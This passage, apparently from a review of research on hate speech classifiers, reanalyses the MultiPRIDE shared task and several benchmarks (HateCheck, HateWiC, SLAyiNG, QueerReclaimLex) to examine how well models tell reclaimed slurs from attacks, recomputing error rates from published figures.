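Even a cue that is related to reclamation can be too crude. Dingeo and Viviani found that reclaimed posts were more often written mainly with first-person forms such as "I" and "we". Rajabi, Ghavidel and Ghahremani (2026), in *Ghavidel-Rajabi at MultiPRIDE*, combined BERT with measurements of each post, and the share of first-person words was the most useful measurement in English. But people also write "I" and "me" when they describe abuse. The classifier wrongly labelled as reclaimed a post whose writer recalled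 being called the f-slur and punching the man who said it. It missed a reclaimed post that began "Proud [f-slur] reporting in", and found only six of the 59 reclaimed posts in the English test set. With more examples, it might have learned to distinguish "I am" from "someone called me".

Results also depend on the random seed, a number that determines the last layer's initial weights and the order of the training posts. Kennedy and colleagues' results varied noticeably between runs even with more than 2,000 hateful Gab posts. With 88 examples of the rare class, the variation could well be larger. Ferrando and colleagues ran each baseline with one seed, so their scores don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

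### Scores in three languages

As baselines, Ferrando and colleagues fine-tuned an Italian BERT, a Spanish BERT and the English RoBERTa, with extra weight on the reclaimed posts. For comparison, a classifier that always answered "not reclaimed" in English would have an F1 of 2 × 626 / (685 + 626), or 0.955, for that class. Its F1 for "reclaimed" would be zero, so its macro-F1 would be 0.48.

| Macro-F1 on the test posts | Italian | Spanish | English |
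|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not reclaimed" | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Baseline | 0.873 | 0.700 | 0.576 |
| Best entry | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |

The English baseline was only 0.10 better than a program that ignores the text, compared with 0.43 for the Italian one. From the published precision and recall, it is possible to work out how many posts each baseline got wrong:

| Baseline | Reclaimed posts found | Other posts labelled reclaimed |
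|---|---|---|
| Italian | 95 of 139 (68%) | 7 of 586 (1%) |
| Spanish | 70 of 88 (80%) | 104 of 497 (21%) |
| English | 26 of 59 (44%) | 107 of 626 (17%) |

The Spanish baseline found a larger share of the reclaimed posts than the Italian one, although it had fewer to train on. It got a lower score because it also labelled many other posts as reclaimed. Ciminelli and colleagues won in Spanish with a classifier that labelled fewer posts as reclaimed. It found 52 of the 88 reclaimed posts and mislabelled 28 others. A platform that mainly wanted to avoid removing reclaimed posts might prefer the baseline, although the baseline would also leave more attacks up.

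Rajabi and colleagues placed first in Italian. Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026) came second, scoring 0.896 with a much simpler classifier, described in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*. It used logistic regression, which adds up one learned weight per feature. The features were single words, pairs of words and strings of two to five letters, with rarer ones counting for more. The classifier had no pretraining and almost no information about word order.

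Crescenzi and colleagues' simple classifier didn't clearly outperform BERT, though. It made 46 mistakes on the 725 test posts, compared with 51 for the BERT baseline and 44 for the winning entry. It found 18 more reclaimed posts than the baseline but also wrongly labelled 13 more of the others, so much of its advantage may come from labelling posts as reclaimed more often.

According to the winning team's paper, its winning run in Spanish used XLM-RoBERTa. Ferrando and colleagues' summary gives the impression that a linear classifier won, because it describes the team as using logistic regression and a similar method. The team's logistic regression scored 0.710 in Spanish and 0.529 in English, compared with 0.778 and 0.550 for XLM-RoBERTa. In earlier tests on the 598 held-out posts, logistic regression was slightly ahead, with 0.758 against 0.740.

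The best English entry, *AVAHI at MultiPRIDE* (Alcántara, Garcia-Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), gave Claude 4.5 Haiku, a large language model, information about reclaimed terms along with each post, and didn't depend on fine-tuning BERT. It found 22 of the 59 reclaimed posts and wrongly labelled 45 others. *SaFe Tweets at MultiPRIDE* (Visconti and Manzi, 2026) came second, with 21 found and 46 wrongly labelled, so the top two entries differed by only one post in each class. The size of the test alone gives the English baseline's recall of 44% a standard error of about six percentage points.

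### Words that give away the Italian label

Ferrando and colleagues counted how often each slur or identity term appeared in reclaimed posts and in other posts. Many users writing in Italian swap two letters in the Italian equivalent of the f-slur, spelling it "forcio". Every post with this spelling, or its plural or feminine form, was reclaimed. Every post with a certain colloquial word for a lesbian was also reclaimed, as were 80% of posts with the feminine form of the slur in its usual spelling. Only 1% of posts with "trans" were reclaimed.

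A classifier could therefore do well in Italian without using context. For example, a program could label a post "reclaimed" whenever it contains the respelled slur, the word for a lesbian or the feminine form. These words make up 52% of the counted terms in reclaimed posts and 0.5% of those in other posts. At those rates, the program would find about 72 of the 139 reclaimed posts in the test and wrongly label about three other posts as reclaimed. Its macro-F1 would be about 0.81, higher than any classifier reached in Spanish or English.

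In Spanish, the words that best distinguish reclaimed posts are two slurs for gay men and one for lesbians. They make up 69% of the counted terms in reclaimed posts and 21% in the others. A list of these three words would score about 0.67, close to the baseline's 0.70. English has no words that separate the two classes this well. The longer form of the f-slur makes up 53% of the counted terms in both classes, so it doesn't help tell them apart. "Queer" is slightly more common in reclaimed posts, but a list with only that word would score about 0.52.

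These rough estimates treat every occurrence as a separate post, and they are optimistic because the words were chosen with the labels already known. But they suggest why Crescenzi and colleagues' classifier did so well, since letter strings such as "forc" identify the respelled slur in all its forms. Crescenzi and colleagues conclude that reclaimed language in Italian posts depends heavily on explicit wording.

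The length of a post also helps to predict the label. Crescenzi and colleagues found that reclaimed posts in the Italian training data averaged 22.5 words and symbols, compared with 36.8 for the others. Rajabi and colleagues report that length was the most useful feature in Italian, but they propose that Italians reclaim slurs in long, carefully argued "manifestos". The averages contradict this explanation, and their method measures only how useful a feature is, not whether long or short posts are more likely to be reclaimed.

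The respelled slur rarely needs disambiguating, because choosing that spelling already shows that the use is playful. The ordinary masculine form is harder to classify, and only 29% of the posts containing it are reclaimed. A macro-F1 of 0.90 over all the Italian posts doesn't show how well a classifier separates reclaimed uses of that form from other uses.

Crescenzi and colleagues' error analysis suggests that these cases remain difficult. They read 20 test tweets that their classifier got wrong. Five contained reclaimed slurs in angry or ironic exchanges, and five quoted slurs to criticise or parody them. In three others, people described themselves, as in one that translates as "I am also a [f-slur]". The classifier missed these three, probably because nothing else in the tweets expressed pride.

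### What data augmentation did

Seven teams tried to make up for the shortage with data augmentation, adding altered or artificial posts to the training data. Several reported large improvements during development that disappeared on the test set.

Vázquez-Ramos, Mata-Vázquez and Pachón-Álvarez (2026), in *I2C At MultiPRIDE*, created variants of reclaimed posts by replacing some words with alternatives generated by BERT. They used the English BERT for Italian, Spanish and English posts. They expanded 342 reclaimed posts to 1,500 this way and cut the other class to 1,500. XLM-RoBERTa then reached a macro-F1 of 0.91 on validation posts, which are held back to check a classifier during development. On the test posts, it scored 0.84 in Italian, 0.71 in Spanish and 0.57 in English.

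The validation score was too high because they set aside the validation posts after creating the variants. They had turned each original reclaimed post into more than four similar posts on average, and they put a random 80% of all posts into training. Almost every reclaimed validation post would therefore have had a near-copy among the training posts. In addition, half of the validation posts were reclaimed, compared with 9% to 19% of the test posts.

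Traina, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *GRUPPETTOZZO at MultiPRIDE*, used back-translation, in which a program translates a post into another language and back again to produce a paraphrase. The table shows the scores of their separate classifiers for each language:

| Macro-F1 | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, no augmentation | 0.901 | 0.732 | 0.629 |
| Validation, best augmentation | 0.970 | 0.905 | 0.919 |
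| Test, with augmentation | 0.883 | 0.729 | 0.529 |

Traina and colleagues call back-translation "pivotal", but their test scores with it are no better than their validation scores without it. They suggest overfitting or a difference between the English training and test posts as explanations. They don't say whether they kept paraphrases of training posts out of the validation set. If they didn't, their validation scores have the same flaw as those of Vázquez-Ramos and colleagues. They also chose among many settings using a validation set with only about 18 original reclaimed English posts, which would make the best-scoring settings look better than they were.

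Dang and colleagues avoided this mistake. They asked large language models to write new examples, mainly reclaimed ones, and left the validation posts unchanged. The number of reclaimed training posts rose from 342 to 2,440. With the new examples, macro-F1 on the test set rose from 0.590 to 0.631 in English but fell slightly in Italian (from 0.859 to 0.841) and Spanish (from 0.771 to 0.759).

The English improvement amounts to six more reclaimed posts found and six more posts wrongly labelled. Dang and colleagues used mDeBERTa with the new examples and XLM-RoBERTa without them, so the change of model could account for all of these differences.

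*Challenger at MultiPRIDE* describes a classifier that combined back-translation through several languages with a program that removed training posts whose labels looked wrong. The classifier scored 0.882 in Italian, 0.677 in Spanish and 0.620 in English, but it was not compared with a version without these steps. Removing posts with suspicious labels is risky when a class is small and varied, because an unusual reclaimed post can look mislabeled.

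Extra posts from another source can make results worse. Crescenzi and colleagues gave their Italian classifier the three most similar posts from a separate collection about homophobia and transphobia, along with how similar they were. Macro-F1 fell from 0.896 to 0.831, and recall for reclaimed posts fell from 81% to 70%. The other collection contained many slurs used as insults, which probably made the slurs in reclaimed posts look more hostile.

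These methods produce new wording more easily than new ways of reclaiming a slur, since a paraphrase of a woman's joke about herself is still the same joke. Back-translation may also remove useful evidence, because a translation program could correct "forcio" to the ordinary slur or replace it with a polite word.

### Fewer examples or less agreement?

The ranking of the three languages fits the idea that more reclaimed examples lead to better results. But there are only three languages to compare, and they also differ in annotator agreement, vocabulary and the pretrained model used for each baseline.

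The English baseline scored lower mostly because it made more errors. Reclaimed posts are also rarer in the English test, which in itself lowers F1, but this effect is small. If the Italian baseline kept its error rates on a test with the English proportions, its macro-F1 would fall only from 0.873 to 0.867.

Dang and colleagues' XLM-RoBERTa provides a better comparison between languages than the baselines, because a single model was trained on all three together. It still scored 0.859 in Italian, 0.771 in Spanish and 0.590 in English, so differences between pretrained models don't explain the gap. The number of examples in each language still might explain it, if training on reclaimed posts in Italian does little to help a model recognize reclamation in English.

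Low agreement offers another explanation, because it makes the labels less reliable. Assuming that alpha approximates the reliability of a single annotator, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely the average votes of one panel of five would correlate with those of another:

correlation = 5 × alpha / (1 + 4 × alpha)

The same kind of measure, a correlation between 0 and 1, can describe how closely a classifier's answers match the labels:

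| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Estimated correlation between two panels | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between the best entry and the labels | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

By this estimate, even a second panel of people would reproduce the English labels poorly. The best classifiers fell short of the estimate in every language, and by the most in English, so disagreement among annotators probably explains much of the pattern but not all of it. The real gap between classifiers and people may be smaller, because a majority vote discards information, so two panels' final labels would correlate less than their average votes.

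Some of the English labels are hard to defend, so a classifier can be marked wrong for a sensible prediction. For example, one writer uses the t-slur only "in reference to working on my cars", but the post is labeled "reclaimed". In another post, which Traina and colleagues list among their classifier's errors, the writer says that "all of my lgbt friends and I" call each other the f-slur. That post is labeled "not reclaimed", although it describes the friendly in-group use that "reclaimed" usually covers.

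Annotators may also have had less information about the English posts. The Italian and Spanish data included users' profile biographies, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as useful context for annotators, but the English source had none. If annotators used the biographies, part of the difference in agreement comes from that extra context and not from how English speakers reclaim slurs.

Disagreement among annotators can cause the shortage of examples. Suppose a post is labeled reclaimed when at least three of five annotators consider it reclaimed, and each annotator considers 20% of posts reclaimed. If they all choose the same posts, 20% of posts get the label. If they choose independently, only about 6% do. The English data may therefore have only 88 reclaimed training posts partly because its annotators disagreed, in which case the number of examples and the level of agreement are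 not separate explanations.

### Separating the causes

Researchers could isolate the effect of having fewer reclaimed examples by keeping only 88 of the 207 reclaimed posts in the Italian training data, along with all 879 others. Reclaimed posts would then make up 9% of the data, as in English. They could repeat this with 20 random selections and five seeds for each, and test every classifier on the same Italian posts. If the number of examples is the main cause, macro-F1 should drop from about 0.87 towards the English 0.58. If it stays above 0.80, something else must explain most of the gap.

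Replacing every slur and identity term with the same placeholder, in both the training and test posts, would test the effect of vocabulary. The classifier would then have to use the rest of the post instead of the respelled slur. A large drop in the Italian scores and almost none in the English ones would confirm that the Italian scores depend on a few words. Scoring only the posts with the ordinary masculine slur would be a simpler check and require no new training.

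The effect of annotator agreement is harder to isolate, because posts on which all five annotators agreed probably also have more obvious wording than disputed posts. Researchers could keep the same posts and make the labels less reliable by replacing each majority label in the training data with the answer of one randomly chosen annotator. This would change the number of examples labeled as reclaimed, so they would need to hold that number constant. Testing on the original majority labels would show how much unreliable training labels affect the score, and testing on single annotators' answers would show how much unreliable test labels lower it.

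All of this would make Italian more like English, and the reverse would be much more expensive. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the English labels would need about 41 annotators per post to be as reliable as the Italian labels are with five. Even then, the majority label would show only what most people call "reclaimed".

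## Testing whether a classifier confuses the uses

Researchers usually test a hate speech classifier on a random sample held out from its training dataset and report one overall score. For example, Röttger's *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models* (2023) gives macro-F1 scores of around 74% for logistic regression and 88% for BERT on one widely used collection of tweets. The 88% may be the weighted F1 that Mozafari and colleagues reported, in which case the two figures aren't fully comparable. Even a correctly measured gain of this size wouldn't show that BERT can tell an attack from a self-description, because so few of the test posts require that distinction.

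### Error rates with and without a term

Suppose a test set has 10,000 posts, of which 100 contain "queer", and a classifier produces these results:

| Posts | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With "queer" | 36 of 40 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Without "queer" | 392 of 560 (70%) | 188 of 9,340 (2%) |
| All | 428 of 600 (71%) | 242 of 9,400 (2.6%) |

The overall false positive rate is only 2.6%, and macro-F1 is 0.83. But the classifier flags 90% of the harmless posts that contain "queer", 45 times the rate for other harmless posts.

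A classifier can have a higher false positive rate for a term and still usually distinguish its hateful uses from its harmless ones. For example, another classifier might flag 20% of the harmless posts with "queer" and 90% of the hateful ones, and its false positive rate for the term would still be ten times the rate for other posts. The classifier in the table flags the same share of both, so a moderator can't tell from its label how the writer used the word. Detecting this confusion requires a test with both hateful and harmless posts that contain the same term.

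The test set also needs enough harmless posts. With 60 of them, a rate of 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points. A test set of 2,500 posts with the same proportions would have only 15, which would raise the standard error to about eight points. Researchers therefore write or collect posts to test particular uses.

### HateCheck: short sentences with agreed labels

Röttger and colleagues chose what HateCheck should cover by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. They settled on 29 kinds of sentence, 18 hateful and 11 harmless, and wrote most of them as templates with a gap for one of seven groups or for a slur. Five annotators checked each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the sentence and others from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences.

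They trained one BERT classifier on the Davidson tweets and the other on about 100,000 tweets collected by Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues. The two had almost the same macro-F1 on held-out tweets, 0.71 and 0.70. The table shows the share of HateCheck sentences that each classifier flagged, along with Perspective's results from December 2020. For harmless sentences, accuracy is 100% minus the share flagged.

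| Kind of sentence | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur used as an attack | Hateful | 60% | 41% | 66% |
| Reclaimed slur | Harmless | 60% | 67% | 72% |
| Slur with an unrelated meaning | Harmless | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Neutral statement about a group | Harmless | 79% | 41% | 16% |
| Positive statement about a group | Harmless | 78% | 47% | 46% |
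| Quotation that condemns hate | Harmless | 73% | 67% | 84% |
| Swearing in an attack on a group | Hateful | 83% | 73% | 100% |
| Swearing with no target | Harmless | 1% | 0% | 2% |

The neutral statements include plain self-descriptions such as "We are a group of [IDENTITY]". The Davidson classifier flagged almost four in five of the neutral statements, a larger share than it flagged of the attacks with slurs.

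The results for swearing are doubtful evidence that the classifiers can distinguish between different uses of a word, although Röttger and colleagues interpret them that way. Among the sentences with swearing, only the hateful ones name a group. A classifier that ignored the swearing and reacted to the group's name would therefore get similar results, and the Davidson classifier does flag most harmless sentences that name a group.

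The average for reclaimed slurs conceals large differences between words:

| Reclaimed term | Sentences | Flagged by BERT (Davidson) | Flagged by BERT (Founta) | Flagged by Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word ending in "-a" | 19 | 2 | 19 | 19 |
| f-slur, short form | 16 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| f-slur, long form | 16 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| "Queer" | 15 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| b-word | 15 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

For most terms, each classifier flagged nearly all the sentences or nearly none, as a word list would. But the Davidson classifier flagged only two of the 19 sentences with the "-a" form of the n-word, while the Founta classifier flagged them all. Both classifiers are the same kind of BERT, so the training tweets must account for most of the difference. Davidson and colleagues' annotators had applied the label "offensive" to many everyday tweets containing the "-a" form or the b-word, and Röttger and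 colleagues counted that label as harmless when they trained the Davidson classifier. The classifier had probably learned that these two words are common in harmless tweets, rather than how people reclaim slurs.

Accuracy also varied with the group named. Each of the seven groups appears in the same 421 sentences, at least 74% of them hateful, so a program that flagged every sentence would be right at least 74% of the time. The Davidson classifier did worse than that for every group. Its accuracy was between 69% and 74% for six of them and 35% for women, so it must have missed more than half of the hateful sentences about women.

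A classifier that flags few sentences overall can still flag most reclaimed slurs. SiftNinja, a commercial filter, detected only 9% of HateCheck's hateful sentences and flagged none of the neutral or positive statements about groups. But it flagged 66 of the 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs (81%), compared with 50% of the sentences that used slurs as attacks.

Good results on HateCheck are harder to interpret than bad ones. Röttger and colleagues point out that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. The test sentences average nine words and have obvious labels, while real posts can be long, ironic or ambiguous. The sentences are also public, so a newer model's training data may include them.

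### Scores that rise when a sentence names a group

With HateCheck's templates, a tester can also change only the group and compare the scores. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, filled 333 templates with each of the seven groups in turn, producing 2,331 sentences. They left out templates with slurs, because slurs for different groups may differ in how hateful they are.

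They subtracted the median score of a template's seven versions from the score of each version. If the median for "I love [IDENTITY]" is 0.20 and the version about Black people scores 0.55, the shift for Black people in that template is +0.35. They then averaged these shifts over all the templates.

Every classifier Jin and colleagues tested gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. The largest average shift was +33.9 percentage points, for Black people, from ToxDect, a relative of BERT whose developers had tried to reduce its bias against African American English and its reliance on identity terms. Nearly all of ToxDect's scores are close to 0 or 1, so this shift means that naming Black people changed roughly a third of the templates, on balance, from unflagged to flagged. Jin and colleagues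 also tested two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a guard model (a language model trained to judge whether text breaks a content policy). The choice of group affected the larger one less.

These shifts aren't false positive rates, because most of the templates are hateful, and a higher score for a hateful sentence isn't a false positive. The shifts also compare groups only with each other, so a classifier that raised its scores equally for all seven groups would have a shift of zero for each, even if it flagged every sentence.

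To see how the shifts affect labels, Jin and colleagues used GPT-HateCheck, a set of more varied sentences written by GPT-3.5. ToxDect detected 96% of the hateful sentences about Black people and 97% of those about Muslims, but only 25% of those about women and 23% of those about disabled people. They then subtracted each group's average shift from the scores. For Perspective, this raised recall for women from 62% to 78%, while precision fell from 98% to 95%. For Black people, precision rose from 84% to 89%, but recall fell from 97% to 84%. Subtracting a constant changes every score for a group by the same amount, so it can't improve how well the scores separate harmful sentences about that group from harmless ones.

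Jin and colleagues also used GPT-4o to identify the emotion in each sentence. This table shows how often the classifiers flagged harmless sentences:

| Classifier | Positive emotion (811 sentences) | Negative emotion (523 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 9% | 68% |
| ToxDect | 15% | 52% |
| Perspective | 5% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3, smaller | 6% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3, larger | 2% | 6% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that classifiers confuse hate with negative emotion. If so, classifiers could be more likely to flag "I'm queer and I'm furious" than "I'm queer and I love my life". But many of the harmless sentences with negative emotion are probably counter-speech that repeats hateful claims, and the classifiers may be reacting to those claims. GPT-HateCheck is also a weak test for slurs. Their example of a reclaimed slur in this dataset is "I love being a proud trans individual!", which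 contains no slur.

### HateWiC: judging one word in its sentence

HateCheck tests whole classifiers, so a failure doesn't show whether BERT represents a word's use poorly or the last layer fails to use that information. *Hateful Word in Context Classification* (Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alaçam, 2024) tested the word's own vector. The paper introduced HateWiC, a dataset of 4,029 example sentences from Wiktionary for 826 terms with at least one offensive or derogatory meaning that refers to people. The annotators' majority labels were almost evenly split between hateful and harmless.

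Hoeken and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the majority label from BERT's vector for the term in each sentence. Accuracy was 75%, compared with 53% for always answering "not hateful". It fell only to 73% when the test terms were missing from the training data, so the network hadn't just memorised which terms were hateful. HateBERT, which has extra training on posts from banned Reddit forums, did no better, with 75% and 71%.

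Much of this success could come from recognising a word's dictionary sense. The network scored slightly higher, at 77%, when it received only BERT's representation of the Wiktionary definition and no example sentence.

The more relevant sentences are those in which the same sense occurs both ways. Wiktionary defines "carrot cruncher" as someone from a rural background. All three annotators found the term harmless where a writer said "I've turned into a carrot cruncher", and strongly hateful where a writer aimed it at someone else. HateWiC has 319 senses with both hateful and harmless examples. The table shows HateBERT's accuracy:

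| Information given to the network | Senses with one label | Senses with both labels |
|---|---|---|
| The term's vector | 82% | 55% |
| The definition | 91% | 44% |
| Both | 91% | 49% |

With only the term's vector, the network scored 55%, barely better than chance, on the task that most resembles separating self-reference from attack. With the definition, it scored below chance, partly because of how the test works. If a sense has one harmless example in the training data and one hateful example in the test, a network that has learned to label that definition harmless will get the test example wrong. The same problem may affect the term's vector to a lesser degree, so 55% could understate how much information the vector contains.

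Disagreement between annotators also limits the possible accuracy. People probably found many of the senses with both labels hard to judge, and a two-to-one majority can easily change with a different annotator. The result still suggests that the difficulty starts before the last layer. BERT's vector for a word captures differences in dictionary meaning much better than differences in attitude within one meaning.

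### SLAyiNG: harmless sentences that people actually wrote

Test sentences written by researchers may not resemble how people talk about themselves. *SLAyiNG* (2025) drew its examples from Reddit forums, podcasts and film subtitles, using more than 500 terms from glossaries of queer slang. GPT-5 Mini first removed sentences in which a term had an ordinary meaning, such as "read" in "I read a great book". One researcher then labelled most of the remaining sentences, colleagues checked samples, and 33 volunteers labelled about an eighth of the dataset. The volunteers mostly agreed with the researcher about which sentences were harmful, but only slightly about whether the author belonged to the group.

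The 3,405 published examples are all harmless, so they can't show how often a classifier misses hate. A smaller test from the same project can show this because it includes 395 harmful sentences along with 395 harmless ones. It covers HateBERT and the simpler filter for training data, and adds Detoxify and ToxiGen RoBERTa, two relatives of BERT trained to detect toxic text. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

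| Classifier | Harmful sentences flagged | Harmless sentences flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler filter (Dolma) | 29% | 6% | 0.43 |
| Detoxify | 55% | 13% | 0.65 |
| ToxiGen RoBERTa | 55% | 12% | 0.66 |
| HateBERT | 80% | 31% | 0.76 |

The simpler filter had few false alarms mainly because it flagged few sentences of any kind. HateBERT had the highest F1 and the most false alarms, so a developer who chose a classifier by F1 would pick the one most likely to remove harmless queer slang. But all four flagged harmful sentences far more often than harmless ones, which the BERT classifiers did not do on HateCheck's slurs.

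Most of the slang terms aren't slurs, which makes the task easier in one respect. Reclaimed slurs received the highest toxicity scores, but some other terms scored about as high, including "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family". A test limited to slurs would miss these errors. Both terms come from drag culture and have roots in Black and Latino communities.

### QueerReclaimLex: one template, eight slurs

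Dorn and colleagues made templates from real tweets to combine natural wording with control over the slur used. From 3 million tweets by about 3,000 users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, they selected tweets that used slurs in potentially harmless ways. They replaced the slur in each with a gap, which gave 109 templates, and filled every gap with each of eight words to produce 872 posts. Five of the words target trans or gender-nonconforming people, and the others are "queer", the f-slur and a slur for lesbians. Two of six gender-queer annotators judged each post for both kinds of author, and the researchers removed 88 cases in which one annotator called a post harmful and the other called it harmless.

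They tested Detoxify, Perspective and three language models that are now several generations old: GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. The language models received the annotators' definition of harm and gave each post a score. A second version of the prompt added whether an in-group or out-group member had written the post. A third added four worked examples, each with an author's identity, a post, an explanation and a score.

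Dorn and colleagues report precision, recall and F1. With an in-group author, 15.5% of the posts were harmful, and this makes it possible to estimate the false positive rate:

false positive rate = recall × (0.155 / 0.845) × (1 − precision) / precision

The estimates below also use F1, to reduce the effect of rounding. The first three columns of figures are for in-group authors.

| Model and prompt | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged (estimate) | F1, in-group author | F1, out-group author |
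|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Detoxify | 66% | 67% | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Perspective | 55% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5, definition only | 97% | 79% | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, with identity | 92% | 52% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5, with identity and examples | 90% | 36% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 2, definition only | 90% | 71% | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA 2, with identity | 92% | 77% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
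| LLaMA 2, with identity and examples | 78% | 21% | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Mistral, definition only | 65% | 37% | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Mistral, with identity | 42% | 17% | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Mistral, with identity and examples | 28% | 11% | 0.30 | 0.61 |

Detoxify flagged harmless and harmful posts by in-group members at about the same rate, and a program that flagged every post would have had a slightly higher F1 score.

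F1 was higher for posts by out-group authors, but this doesn't mean the models judged those posts better. Annotators considered 82.4% of them harmful, so a program that flagged them all would get an F1 of 0.90, higher than any of the models. The models' precision was between 0.78 and 0.87, close to the 0.82 that a program would get by flagging posts at random.

Telling the models the author's identity had mixed effects. GPT-3.5 flagged far fewer harmless posts by insiders and found more of the harmful posts by outsiders, with recall rising from 64% to 80%. LLaMA 2 also flagged more harmful posts by outsiders but became slightly stricter with insiders. Mistral flagged fewer posts of every kind. Dorn and colleagues conclude that F1 fell by an average of 19.8% when the models were told that the author was in-group, but their table shows average F1 for in-group authors rising from 0.33 to 0.35.

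Worked examples helped more, cutting LLaMA 2's false positive rate from 77% to 21% while it still found 78% of the harmful posts. GPT-3.5 also improved, but Mistral's lower false positive rate came with a recall of only 28%. The definition in the prompt made the task easier than ordinary moderation. Most of its criteria applied only to outsiders, so identifying the author as an insider ruled out most grounds for flagging a post.

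### How much depends on the choice of slur

Every template appears with all eight slurs, so Dorn and colleagues could measure how much the slur alone affected the scores. They predicted each model's scores using only the slur and calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that the prediction accounts for.

For the annotators' labels, R² was at most 0.05. With only the definition in the prompt, it was at least 0.19 for each of the three language models, and it fell as the prompts included more context. The models gave their highest scores to the f-slur, the t-slur and another slur for trans women. Their scores therefore depended more on which slur was used than the annotators' labels did, although most of the variation in the scores had other causes.

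A low R² wouldn't prove that a model ignores slurs. If a model gave every post with a slur a score of 0.9, the choice of slur would have no effect on the score, even if the presence of a slur fully explained it. To measure the effect of a slur's presence, researchers need the same templates with neutral words such as "gay", which Dorn and colleagues propose for future work. Kennedy and colleagues' news articles come closer to such a test for identity terms, but they contain few slurs.

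### What an F1 of 0.24 means

The study's most prominent result is an F1 score of at most 0.24 on the 464 posts with signs of an in-group author. This seems to show that models perform worst when the text itself indicates who is speaking.

But almost none of these posts were harmful. The published recalls, such as 0.93, 0.87, 0.73 and 0.47, are all fifteenths (14/15, 13/15, 11/15 and 7/15), which suggests the subset had 15 harmful posts. Thirty would also fit the recalls, but GPT-3.5's precision of 0.05 would then mean it flagged more than the subset's 464 posts. With 15 harmful posts, a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 15/464, or 0.03, and an F1 of 2 × 15 / (464 + 15), or about 0.06.

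When harmful posts are so rare, even a good classifier gets a low F1. Suppose it found all 15 harmful posts and wrongly flagged 5% of the 449 harmless ones, or about 22. Its F1 would be 2 × 15 / (37 + 15), or 0.58.

The false positive rate doesn't have this problem. With only the definition, GPT-3.5 found 14 of the 15 harmful posts. A precision of 0.05 means that it flagged about 14/0.05 = 280 posts, so about 266 of the 449 harmless posts were false alarms, or 59%. Because the published precision is rounded, the true rate could be as low as 54%. The table gives the middle of the possible range for each model:

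| Model and prompt | F1, clear insiders | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged, clear insiders | Harmless posts flagged, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 0.08 | 9 of 15 | 45% | 67% |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 7 of 15 | 19% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5, definition only | 0.10 | 14 of 15 | 56% | 79% |
| LLaMA 2, definition only | 0.11 | 13 of 15 | 47% | 71% |
| LLaMA 2, with identity and examples | 0.23 | 11 of 15 | 15% | 21% |
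| Mistral, definition only | 0.15 | 11 of 15 | 27% | 37% |
| Mistral, with identity and examples | 0.24 | 5 of 15 | 5% | 11% |

The models with F1 scores of 0.24 or less behaved very differently from one another. GPT-3.5 flagged more than half of the harmless posts by clear insiders, which would make it useless for moderating such posts. Mistral with worked examples flagged only about one in 20 of them, but it missed ten of the 15 harmful posts.

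The last two columns show that every model flagged a smaller share of harmless posts when the author was clearly an insider. The models may have made some use of words such as "us", or these posts may have sounded less hostile. F1 was still lower for these posts because the share of harmful posts fell from 15.5% to 3.2%.

The comparison is approximate because the published figures are not fully consistent. If exactly 15.5% of all posts were harmful, some models would have flagged more harmless posts outside the subset than there were. The false positive rates for all posts are therefore probably somewhat too high. But the true share of harmful posts would have to be below about 12% for any model to have a higher false positive rate for clear insiders than for all posts.

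### Templates that Detoxify had already flagged

The rates for Detoxify have a further problem because Dorn and colleagues had used its high scores to select the original tweets. In effect, they collected many of Detoxify's mistakes and then tested it on them. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of harmless posts. If researchers test it on only that 10%, its false positive rate will be 100%.

Detoxify's estimated rate was 67% rather than 100%, probably because the researchers had replaced the original slurs and some of the replacements lowered its score. The selection affects the other models less directly, but they may make some of the same mistakes as Detoxify, especially Perspective, because the Google unit that developed it was also the source of Detoxify's training data. Posts that all of these models handle easily had little chance of entering the test.

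*SLAyiNG* compares Detoxify's F1 of 0.65 on a balanced test of slang sentences with its 0.25 on QueerReclaimLex, and takes the gap as confirmation that reclaimed slurs are especially hard to classify. Part of the gap arises because 50% of the posts in the balanced test were harmful, compared with 15.5% in QueerReclaimLex. With the same error rates as on the slang sentences, Detoxify's F1 would be about 0.48 if 15.5% of posts were harmful. The remaining difference could come from the slurs, from how Dorn and colleagues selected the tweets for QueerReclaimLex, or from both. To separate these causes, researchers would need new templates built from tweets chosen without using Detoxify's scores.

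## Changing the training to reduce false alarms

Developers can try to reduce these errors by changing the training posts, the weight of each post or the way the model learns from them. Deleting identity terms or penalising the model for relying on them reduced false alarms on Gab, but both methods need a list of terms. In MultiPRIDE, teams added artificial examples, which barely improved their test scores. Researchers have tried several other corrections, mostly without testing them on reclaimed slurs.

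### Adding harmless posts

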